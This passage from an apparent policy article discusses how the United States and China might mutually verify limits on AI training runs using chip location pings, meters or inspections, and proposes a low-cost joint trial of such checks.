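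A shared fear of dangerous AI might be a stronger motive. If both governments came to believe that an uncontrolled training run threatened them, each would want proof that the other was not doing one and would have to offer the same in return. Verifying a ban on certain training runs would require meters or inspections as well as pings.

The United States would also have to accept reciprocal checks on its own chips. These would cover far more chips in American data centres than in Chinese ones, and some of the American chips do sensitive work for the government. Washington could exclude military sites, but China would then exclude its own, and either side could hide a training run in one. American officials would have to accept circuits that China had helped to specify, and they would probably suspect a backdoor, as Beijing did with the H20.

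Both sides could accept pings more easily than any other mechanism, because a ping reveals little and cannot switch anything off. Avellar argues that using checks for export controls would test them before any international agreement depended on them, and Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up research on verification between parties that distrust each other. A joint trial would be cheap, with servers costing about $500,000 a year at IAPS's price if each country offered one declared data centre and ran ten landmarks. Within months, the trial could show how precisely pings locate chips inside China and whether either government would let the other's servers reach its data centres.
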